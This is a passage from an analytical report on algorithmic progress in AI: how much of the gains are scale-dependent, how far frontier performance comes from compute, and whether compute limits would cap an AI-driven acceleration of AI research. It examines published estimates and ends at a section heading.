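They estimated most of the gains from published results. For the Transformer, they used the 2017 translation experiments that introduced it. It matched or beat the best earlier English-to-French system with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP instead of 7.7 × 10^19, a 23-fold saving, and another comparison gave about 50-fold. They estimated gains of 7x–11x for mixture of experts and 4.8x–7x for sparse attention, in which each token relates to only some of the earlier ones. They placed all three in the compute-dependent group. Layer normalisation (the rescaling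 step inside the network) and rotary embeddings (the newer encoding of word order) gave about 1.7x each, and they placed both in the other group.

Multiplying these estimates and comparing the groups on a log scale gives the compute-dependent innovations a share of 86% to 89%, close to the MIT team's 88%. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Henry Josephson, a member of the team, put the share at "perhaps ~99%" but did not show a calculation.

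The team then tested some of these methods on two small language models, one with about 50 million parameters and one with about 110 million. Each run lasted 50,000 training steps, well short of the roughly 600,000 that full training would take. The results are compute-equivalent gains, so a number below 1 means that the method wasted compute:

| Method | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
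|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues interpret the first two rows as support for their framework, since both methods improved with model size. But both stayed below 1, which means they still did harm in the larger model, though less than in the smaller one. No method in the experiment helped more in the larger model. The supposedly compute-independent methods helped less there, and their combined gain fell by almost half.

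The table's gain of 0.96 for sparse attention in the larger model also looks wrong. Sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, compared with 3.542 for the unmodified model, so by the team's own definition the gain should be above 1. Multi-query attention fits poorly in the compute-dependent group, because its main benefit is faster inference. And the team didn't compare the Transformer with an older design or test mixture of experts, though these two innovations account for most of its estimated gains.

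Other studies offer better evidence on how individual methods change with scale. Mixture of experts seems to become more valuable in larger runs. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) predicts a gain of over 7x at 10^22 FLOP for a model that uses about 3% of its parameters for each token, though this comes from a fitted formula and not from a training run of that size. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture of experts as a constant 2x gain. If it depends on scale instead, little remains of the 2.6x that they attributed to everything other than scale-dependent changes.

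By contrast, newer optimisers, the rules for adjusting a model's parameters, help less as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) carefully tested ten optimisers and found that the fastest had a 1.4x speed advantage over the standard choice in models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1x at 1.2 billion. An improvement that looks good in a small experiment may therefore help little in frontier models.

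Data filtering also loses some of its value with scale. A small model learns most from a small selection of the best text, but a large one would have to reread that selection many times. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), the best selection to train on from one text collection moved from the top 3% towards the top 10% as compute grew. For another collection, the researchers predict that the top 30% will be best at 10^23 FLOP. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) concludes that with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. So the 12x that Patel and Han measured for data would probably shrink in a frontier run, as they point out. However, their experiment left out synthetic data and text written by experts, which are other ways to improve data.

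Post-training has no equivalent of the LSTM comparison. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how performance rises during reinforcement learning. Performance follows an S-shaped curve, and some training recipes level off higher than others. Once a better recipe passes the old one's ceiling, no amount of compute would let the old one catch up, so the compute-equivalent gain becomes infinite. But many details of a recipe affect only how quickly it approaches its ceiling.

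Reinforcement learning may also need to start with a capable model, because a model that never succeeds gives it nothing to reinforce. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) gives this as a reason to think reasoning training depends on scale, but says the evidence isn't conclusive.

### Does compute drive algorithmic progress?

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growing compute budgets, more than new ideas, may explain most of the measured progress. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1x a year. Each increase widens the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, so measured efficiency rises even in a year without new algorithms.

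But the gain depends on both the growth in compute and the invention of the Transformer, which has the steeper slope. The same growth would have improved models much less without the Transformer, whose advantage would have stayed at its 2017 level if compute hadn't grown. So calling 88% of the gain scale-dependent doesn't mean that compute produced 88% of it. The team estimates that the Transformer was already about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2017 budgets. That is more than half of the 3,360x on a log scale, and none of it required the later growth in compute.

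The measured gain also depends on the baseline. As budgets grow, the efficiency of Transformers with mixture of experts rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not relative to ordinary Transformers, over which their advantage is assumed to be a constant 2x. A developer that already uses Transformers doesn't get the 63% annual gain, because its own methods haven't changed. This affects any forecast that applies a historical rate, such as 3x a year, to a future in which compute stops growing.

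Forethought, a research organisation, estimated how much algorithmic efficiency would have improved in the past if training compute had been frozen. Using the earlier version of the MIT results, it found that efficiency rose 21,400x between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have risen only 155x at a constant 10^18 FLOP, with nearly all of that smaller gain coming from the Transformer. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7. Forethought concludes that a legal limit on the size of training runs would hold back capabilities for longer than the usual rates of algorithmic progress imply.

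Freezing compute at today's budgets could have a different effect from freezing it at 10^18 FLOP. If someone found a method that scales better than the Transformer, developers could immediately use it in very large runs and get most of its benefit without more chips. Forethought accepts that scale dependence could raise or lower a forecast of progress under a freeze. How likely such a discovery is and how much compute it would take are separate questions.

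Recent progress fits the compute explanation less well. Anson Ho noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do. The MIT paper stops in 2023, before reasoning models, and leaves out post-training.

Algorithms affect how much a developer gains from having more compute than its rivals. Based on the fitted exponents, a developer with a hundred times its rival's compute would have a reducible loss about 27% lower if both used LSTMs, and about 35% lower if both used Transformers. Publishing the Transformer therefore helped everyone but increased the advantage of having more compute. Better optimisers and data filters help the smaller developer more.

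## How much of the best models' performance comes from compute?

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT, estimates that 80% to 90% of the best models' performance comes from compute. It is the fullest attempt to answer this question and uses models released up to March 2025. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks and had probably taken less training compute. Much of the conflict between these results comes from differences in which models are treated as the frontier and which compute is counted.

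### A regression on 809 models

Mertens and his colleagues collected the training compute of 809 language models and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They then fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + residual

Here y is a model's score as a fraction, corrected for lucky guesses, and C is its training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, a scale on which the same increase changes the score less when it is near 0% or 100%. The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, which would take a model from 50% to 69%, or from 80% to 90%.

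The period term represents what the whole field learned, and is the same for all models released in the same period. There are three periods, each nine to twelve months long. The developer term gives each of ten large developers a constant advantage or disadvantage relative to small ones, from private methods, better data or good engineering. Whitfill's main complaint about the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues was that it had no developer term. The residual is whatever the other terms leave unexplained for a particular model.

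Dividing any of these terms by β (0.789) converts it into compute. Models in the last period scored 0.692 higher in log-odds than equally large models in the first, and 10^(0.692/0.789) is 7.5, so shared progress had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute. Oddly, the middle period already shows the full gain, which, taken literally, means the field improved a great deal by early 2024 and then stopped improving.

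By the same conversion, DeepSeek is 2.3 times as compute-efficient as small developers, and Microsoft is about 60 times as efficient. Efficiency also varies widely among models from a single large developer. After adjusting for release period, a model at the 10th percentile would need 41 times more compute than one at the 90th percentile to perform as well.

These factors reflect more than clever training methods. Microsoft and Nvidia, whose factors are about equally high, have both built small models with the help of larger ones, Microsoft through synthetic data and Nvidia through distillation. The compute figures for the small models leave out the compute used for the larger ones. For OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, the statistical uncertainty is too large to rule out that they have no advantage.

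### Why the answer is both 32% and 88%

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, developer and period together explain about 21%, and the remaining 47% is unexplained. Among the 122 models from large developers, compute explains 45%. These shares measure differences between models, so they depend on which models are in the sample and don't capture the effect of a method that every developer uses. For example, the Transformer explains almost none of the variation because nearly all of these models use it.

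Mertens and colleagues examined the best-scoring model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in their last, GPT-4.5. They added up the estimated terms for each model and found that compute made up 77% of the sum for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5.

The logarithm of compute has no natural zero, however, so these percentages depend on where the count starts. Working back from the published coefficients, both come out right if the count starts at about 10^18 FLOP, a very small training run. Starting at 10^22 FLOP would give 52% and 81%. The change from one model to another doesn't have this problem, and the researchers report that too, in log-odds:

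| Contribution | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded separately) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute accounts for more than all of the improvement, because GPT-4.5 did worse than the equation predicts for an OpenAI model of its size. Below the frontier, by contrast, the least compute a large developer used to reach 15% fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP. Shared progress and the developers' own advantages offset the reduction in compute about equally. When small developers are included, the fall is nearly 8,000-fold.

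Part of the 50-fold fall is due to distillation. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and retraining the smaller version with the original as teacher. The retraining alone would take about 10^21.4 FLOP.

### The weak points in the frontier result

Closed developers rarely publish their training compute, so Mertens and his colleagues took estimates for 16 models from the website LifeArchitect.ai. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is 10^27.6, or about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI gives 6.4 × 10^25 in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, roughly 60 times less. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* puts GPT-4.5 at ten times GPT-4's compute, which would be about 2 × 10^26. With β unchanged, compute would contribute 1.5 of the 2.5 points with the lowest estimate and 1.9 with the middle one. The lowest is a poor substitute, though, because Epoch AI inferred it from GPT-4.5's benchmark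 scores, so using it to explain benchmark scores would be circular.

The researchers repeated the analysis without the 16 doubtful models. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, and they attributed 1.5 points of its improvement over Llama 2 to compute. Their table lists a total improvement of 2.5 points, but the two models' scores imply about 1.8. They put DeepSeek-V3's training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches a calculation with all 671 billion of its parameters. But the model is a mixture of experts that uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, so its training took closer to 3 × 10^24 FLOP. With that figure, compute contributes only about 0.5 of the 1.8 points. DeepSeek's efficiency factor of 2.3 is probably much too low for the same reason.

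The starting point matters just as much. Llama 2 was the best model of its period in the dataset, but GPT-4 had come out four months earlier and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used about 26 times as much compute. Between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, the top model's compute supposedly grew 5,000-fold in 19 months. At the usual frontier rate, which Epoch AI puts at about 5x a year, it would have grown 13-fold. Most of the 5,000-fold increase therefore comes from comparing an open model some way behind the frontier with a closed one at it, and from the high compute figure for GPT-4.5.

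Extra compute may also improve performance less at the frontier than β suggests. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the equation to the larger half of the big developers' models, β fell to 0.47. At that rate, compute would contribute 1.7 of the 2.5 points, and shared progress would be worth about 50x instead of 7.5x. The 50x is very uncertain because it rests on 61 models, but this subsample is the closest to the frontier.

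Another difficulty is that a developer's methods improve as its budget grows. Each developer's term is constant, so if OpenAI's data and training recipes improved faster than everyone else's while its models got bigger, β includes some of that improvement. The 809 models also provide fewer than 809 independent observations, because 770 of the leaderboard entries derive from 211 base models.

The researchers tried shorter time periods, which barely changed the results. They also let β differ between periods, since scale-dependent innovations should make it rise over time. It rose by about a quarter, but the increase was well within the margin of error. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, compute's share for the best model was 75% at the start and 73% at the end, with shared progress of 11x. So the broad pattern doesn't depend on MMLU-Pro alone, although the results on both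 benchmarks rely on the same compute figures.

Those figures all equal 6 × parameters × training tokens. The formula is reasonable for pre-training, but it misses most reinforcement learning and all inference. The study therefore excludes ten reasoning models, including o1, which means it ends just as developers were changing how they used their chips. When those models are included, frontier progress depends less on scale, but compute is still the biggest factor.

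### GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Each earlier generation of GPT used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training to continue that pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) judges that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, but says the exact numbers are uncertain.

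Its explanation is that OpenAI could gain more by spending the money on post-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then reasoning methods made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that with these methods a model needs roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute to reach the same performance, though the saving varies by benchmark and the estimate rests on limited data. For example, a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now need $20 million and $2 million.

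Applying the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself would have been slow, because a larger model takes longer to run through each practice task and the methods needed a lot of testing and new training data. OpenAI was in a hurry because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI saw it as a disaster that GPT-4.5 did worse at coding than a smaller Claude model.

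Extra pre-training still improved performance as expected in GPT-4.5. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* fitted a trend to Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which came out within eight months of one another and so had fairly similar methods. GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4 and improved on it by at least as much as that trend predicted. However, reasoning training produced a larger improvement with less compute.

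GPT-5 was not the only exception. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than about three times GPT-4's training compute, by Epoch AI's count. Bigger training runs didn't produce clearly better models. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) concludes that most progress in the two years to May 2025 was algorithmic. It predicts that a new model trained with GPT-4's compute and the latest methods would not be much worse than o3, then one of OpenAI's best models.

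The rates of algorithmic progress given earlier in the report make this plausible. If compute tripled between GPT-4 and o3 and efficiency grew 3x a year for two years, compute accounts for a third of the growth in effective compute. If efficiency grew 10x a year, compute accounts for about a fifth. Those rates partly measure catch-up progress, so compute's true share may be higher, but compute or efficiency would have to have grown at very different rates for it to reach 88%.

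### Where the compute went instead

Compute for one stage of training can grow much faster than total training compute. If post-training starts at 1% of pre-training compute, a developer can increase it a hundredfold while only doubling the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for reasoning training could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take eight months. OpenAI reported using ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, and Redwood Research guesses that o3's reinforcement learning took about as much chip time as GPT-4's pre-training. So the models of 2025 benefited from a large increase in compute for post-training, the one stage where more compute had recently become valuable.

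The progress didn't come from compute alone. Developers could have spent the same chips on reinforcement learning in 2023, but they didn't yet have methods that made it worthwhile. Nor were chips the tightest limit on reinforcement learning in 2025. Redwood Research thought developers were short of useful environments, the automatically marked practice tasks that reinforcement learning requires, and expected them to run into compute limits fairly soon afterwards.

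Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the training budget, a developer can't triple that part without greatly increasing the whole budget. Epoch AI therefore expected the slow growth in training compute to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5.

Counting only the compute used in final training runs leaves out research compute and any compute reused from earlier models. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, even though the final run took less. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, also sees some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5, which would have reused some of GPT-4.5's compute.

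Inference also took a growing share of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and R&D (research and training) in 2025, whereas R&D had the larger share in 2024. The shift is consistent with the rise of reasoning models, which generate far more text per answer, but OpenAI also serves around a billion users, and the figures don't separate the effect of longer reasoning from that of more customers. Counting operations also doesn't fully measure what developers can do with their chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6x.

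Inference makes it harder to say what percentage of the best models' performance comes from compute, because a reasoning model's score depends partly on how long it can reason before answering. If two models have the same training compute and one scores higher by writing ten times as much, a regression on training compute attributes the difference to better methods, even though part of it comes from the extra compute that the developer or customer pays for with every answer.

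### Pre-training since GPT-5

In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its base models (models before most post-training) on data they had not seen in training, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 (lower is better), GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models below 0.8. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 on this measure, although it came almost three years later. If so, most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pre-training, with GPT-4.5 as an exception.

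Measurement error could partly explain the flat stretch. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the later models would look worse than they are. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, also suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that the sample of unseen data was small but still considers the flat stretch real.

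From GPT-5.3 onwards, the loss fell quickly again. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the series as confirmation that pre-training still has room to improve. Anthropic published its own curve in December, and its loss also falls over time. Kaplan (2026), who presents that curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss doesn't depend on the later reinforcement learning stage. Finished models can therefore improve rapidly even when the loss is steady.

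A falling loss could come from larger runs, better methods or better data, and outsiders can't tell these apart without compute figures. No developer of a closed frontier model released in 2026 appears to have published its compute figure. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the 5x trend had continued, the largest run would have exceeded 3 × 10^27 FLOP by then. GPT-6 Astra came out that month, but no public figure is available to check the prediction that it would use more compute than GPT-4.5. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the steep improvement of 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, without saying how much each contributed.

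## Does finding better algorithms itself take compute?

To find out whether a new method works, researchers have to train models with it. If useful tests need a lot of compute, a developer that can't get more chips will also fall behind in algorithms, but if small tests are enough, it can keep finding improvements with the hardware it has. Most of the evidence is about how fast frontier AI can advance, and how much faster it would advance if AI systems did the research.

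### What past innovations cost to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used by the experiments in the paper that introduced it and recorded how much hardware the team used. The experiments behind the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 running at half its maximum speed could repeat them all in under a day.

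Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible amount of calculation. Some methods do the same mathematics faster, so nobody needs a long training run to check that the resulting model is as good. Testing them may still require many chips at once. ZeRO, a way of spreading the memory load of training across chips, required hardware about as fast as 50 H100s, but only for short tests.

The compute used to develop the other innovations grew about 2.5x a year (95% interval 1.9x–3.4x), and the speed of the hardware grew about 2.1x a year. Chip performance per dollar improved only about 1.3x a year, so teams were also spending more. If the trend continues, the median innovation in this group will take about 10^24 FLOP in 2028. That is at most a tenth of Barnett's figure for the frontier training runs of 2025. Those runs have grown about 5x a year, so the typical published experiment has become smaller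 relative to the frontier.

Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have fitted under a legal limit on compute. A cap at the amount used to train GPT-2, or at eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of them. He concludes that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The count may also overstate their effect, because researchers under a cap would find ways to use less compute, such as stopping unpromising experiments early.

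But the count gives every innovation the same weight, whether it saved 1% of compute or 90%. The Transformer would have fit under either cap, yet a developer confined to small runs would have gained much less from it, because its advantage grows with scale. More importantly, the figures cover only successful, published experiments. They leave out failures, the earlier work each team built on, and most of the later runs that tested whether the method still worked in large models, so they understate the compute used in the whole search.

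### How developers divide their research compute

Company budgets do include the failures. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024 went to final training runs. Epoch based this on press reports of OpenAI's total spending and its own estimates of the cost of training each model released between April 2024 and March 2025. The other 90% includes small tests, practice for large training runs and models that OpenAI never released.

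Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), disclosed their R&D compute spending in January 2026 as they prepared to go public. Because they publish most of their models, Epoch AI could make the same comparison for them, and it found that final runs were a minority of the spending at both. MiniMax put a larger share into final runs than OpenAI did, but Zhipu didn't. Followers might need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works, but three companies are too few to establish a pattern.

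These budgets show that developers find experiments worth paying for, but not that progress would stop without them. According to Cunningham and colleagues, if a developer divides its research budget well, the share it spends on an input equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. A developer that spends 60% of its research budget on experiments would then get 0.6% more research effort from 1% more experiment compute. This reasoning applies to small changes, so we can infer little from it about what would happen if the number of researchers grew a thousandfold while the chips stayed the same.

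Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that well-funded developers have an advantage in inventing algorithms because they can run more experiments. Google and OpenAI developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Their record is some evidence for this claim, but these companies can also outbid everyone else for researchers, so it doesn't separate the effect of chips from that of talent. A shortage of compute can also lead a developer to try risky methods that use less of it.

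Researchers have given different answers at different times. In 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a survey of more than 400 AI researchers, who were more likely to see talent than compute as the main limit on their work. But the survey covered the whole field, and few AI researchers build frontier models.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five researchers who had all worked at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine a company that replaced each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company would have enough extra chips to run the copies, but its compute for experiments and training would keep growing at the usual rate. The researchers guessed that this 900-fold increase in thinking might make AI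 progress 2 to 20 times faster. Most named the time that experiments take to run as the main obstacle, and one said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips.

They expected the biggest gains in small experiments, where writing the code often takes longer than running it. Large experiments would benefit less, since teams usually find bugs at a smaller scale first. They disagreed about how far small experiments could replace large ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might have done nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2. A team testing it on those earlier models could have wrongly rejected it.

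### Researchers and chips in one formula

The formula that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used for algorithmic progress is a production function, which says how much output a given set of inputs yields. It can include researchers as well if research effort, F, takes the place of experiment compute:

dG/dt ∝ G^(1−β) × F^λ

As before, G is algorithmic efficiency and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort yields fewer than twice as many discoveries, for example because teams duplicate one another's work.

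Research effort combines experiment compute K with research labour L:

F = (½K^r + ½L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The two halves give compute and labour equal weight, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of K × L.) Suppose that both inputs start at 1 and that labour grows while compute stays fixed. Research effort then rises as follows:

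| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 1.6x | 2x | 2.25x |
| 1,000x | 2x | 32x | 266x |
| 1,000,000x | 2x | 1,000x | about 250,000x |

The elasticity hardly affects the outcome when labour increases fourfold, but almost entirely determines it when labour increases a thousandfold. If the pace of progress is proportional to research effort, the interviewees' guess of a 2x to 20x speed-up from 900 times the labour corresponds to elasticities between 0.5 and about 0.93. These are all below 1, though only just at the upper end.

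### One estimate far above 1 and another at zero

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, σ, from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wanted to do. Under that assumption, σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. Compute became much cheaper over the decade, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From 27 observations, each for one company in one year, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes.

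Whitfill and Wu then changed the compute input from total FLOP to the number of experiments researchers can run at close to the size of the largest training runs. On this view, researchers need experiments of that size because results from tiny models may not carry over. If the largest training runs grow a hundredfold, each experiment takes a hundred times the compute. They therefore measured the input as research compute divided by training compute, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean the inputs are needed in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels.

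Suppose a unit of compute becomes 10 times cheaper while the largest training run grows 1,000-fold. An experiment at 1% of the frontier's size then costs 100 times as much as before. In either account, the company spends a larger share of its research budget on compute, but the explanation differs. If the input is raw compute, the company bought much more of it because it had become cheaper, as one does with a good substitute. If the input is near-frontier experiments, the company spent more on them even though they had become more expensive, presumably because its researchers couldn't do without them.

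The statistics give some support to the second version. Adding the size of training runs to the regression changed the estimate a lot, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right input. But the data for that version are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, the ratio press reports gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their data.

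Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in the same year. The gap probably comes from different definitions of "training", since much of it never leads to a released model. A wrong ratio would not matter if the ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both estimates could be off, the second one badly.

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories randomly vary how much staff and experiment compute each team gets, then compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

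### Would compute stop a runaway speed-up?

The elasticity matters most for a software intelligence explosion, a scenario in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without additional hardware. Once an AI can replace a human researcher, the supply of research labour depends on how efficient the algorithms are. Doubling their efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many copies of the AI, which then find further improvements.

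In Whitfill and Wu's model, whether the loop accelerates depends on how easily labour can replace compute, measured by σ, and on how quickly ideas get harder to find. If σ is above 1, labour can easily replace compute, and doubling G eventually doubles research effort. This multiplies discoveries by 2^λ, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas divides the growth rate by 2^β, so progress speeds up if λ is larger than β. If σ is 1, the condition is stricter because λ is multiplied by labour's weight in research. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, and an explosion can happen only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion by themselves.

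Sceptics point out that σ tends to be below 1 elsewhere in the economy. Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing and argued that a value like this would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson converted such estimates into speed limits. With equal weights and fixed compute, an unlimited supply of researchers can multiply research effort by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)):

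| Elasticity of substitution | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2x |
| 0.71 | 6x |
| 0.83 | 32x |
| 0.87 | 102x |
| 0.91 | 1,024x |
| 1 | no limit |

The economic estimates Davidson had heard of range from about 0.45 to 0.87. He thinks the value for AI research is near the top of that range or above it, most likely between 0.83 and 1. He argues partly that the estimates don't apply to a software explosion, because they typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, and a software explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more. The estimates also tend to rise when economists look at longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around the input that has become plentiful, and fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise in days.

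Manufacturing data also don't measure the effect of workers becoming cleverer. The median guess among eight AI researchers in a survey that Davidson cites was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. AI researchers can also often learn something from a small model, whereas a factory can't replace a production run with a miniature version.

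Davidson's most direct reply is that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, so an input that the sceptics treat as fixed actually grows. The sceptics could answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and their number doesn't rise, because more efficient algorithms also raise the frontier. Davidson responds that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments over the past decade, since training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed down, and he sees no sign that it did.

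This is a good argument with two weaknesses. Some of the measured progress came from methods whose advantage grows with training compute, so the yearly rate of progress could have stayed steady even if researchers were finding fewer new ideas. Laboratories also roughly doubled or tripled their staff each year in the early 2020s, which may have made up for scarcer experiments. Barnett's data support Davidson's view, since the compute behind published innovations grew more slowly than the compute used in frontier training runs. But Barnett's catalogue misses most of the later large-scale tests, which are the experiments in dispute.

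Davidson also considers speed limits below 10x implausible, after thinking through what unlimited researchers could do and discussing it with people in the field. Interviews that Forethought published a month earlier give his view less support. An elasticity between 0.83 and 1 implies that 900 times the labour would speed up research by 10x to 30x, but the interviewees estimated 2x to 20x. However, they were considering copies of existing staff, whereas Davidson expects the AI researchers to become smarter as well.

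He defines a software intelligence explosion as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware, and estimates a 10–40% chance of one happening despite compute bottlenecks. He expects the bottleneck to have little effect until AI labour exceeds the human contribution by several orders of magnitude.

### A model of AI labour without experiments

Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI considers a different shortage in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He divides AI research into tasks that AI systems can do and tasks that only humans can do, and assumes that doing more of one kind does little to make up for a lack of the other. He defines capability as the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as how much work a chip running an AI model produces on those tasks.

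An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require humans limit progress, however many AI researchers there are. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks without increasing the total supply of research labour. Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return that must exceed 1, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research must produce more than one doubling of what the next round of research needs.

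For capability, Tadepalli uses the growth in time horizons. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that they have doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to algorithms and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. This gives a return of 3.45, well above the threshold. For efficiency, he divides a growth rate of 0.92 a year (2.5x) by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86 (about 2.4x), and gets 1.07. When he varied all the inputs at random within their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 draws. He stresses that the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together.

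The model omits experiment compute, as Tadepalli himself says, and adding it could change the answer. Suppose that staff and experiment compute have equal weight in research and an elasticity of 1, and that experiment compute grew threefold a year while efficiency improved. Research effort would then have grown faster than staff alone, which lowers the return on it from 1.07 to 0.94. With fixed hardware, only half of the growth in AI labour would carry over to research effort, so an explosion would require half of that return, about 0.47, to exceed 1. The same calculation using Anson Ho's guess that efficiency grows 10x a year gives 1.17, just enough for an explosion. The result therefore depends at least as much on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress as on the elasticity.

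### How much has AI sped up AI research so far?

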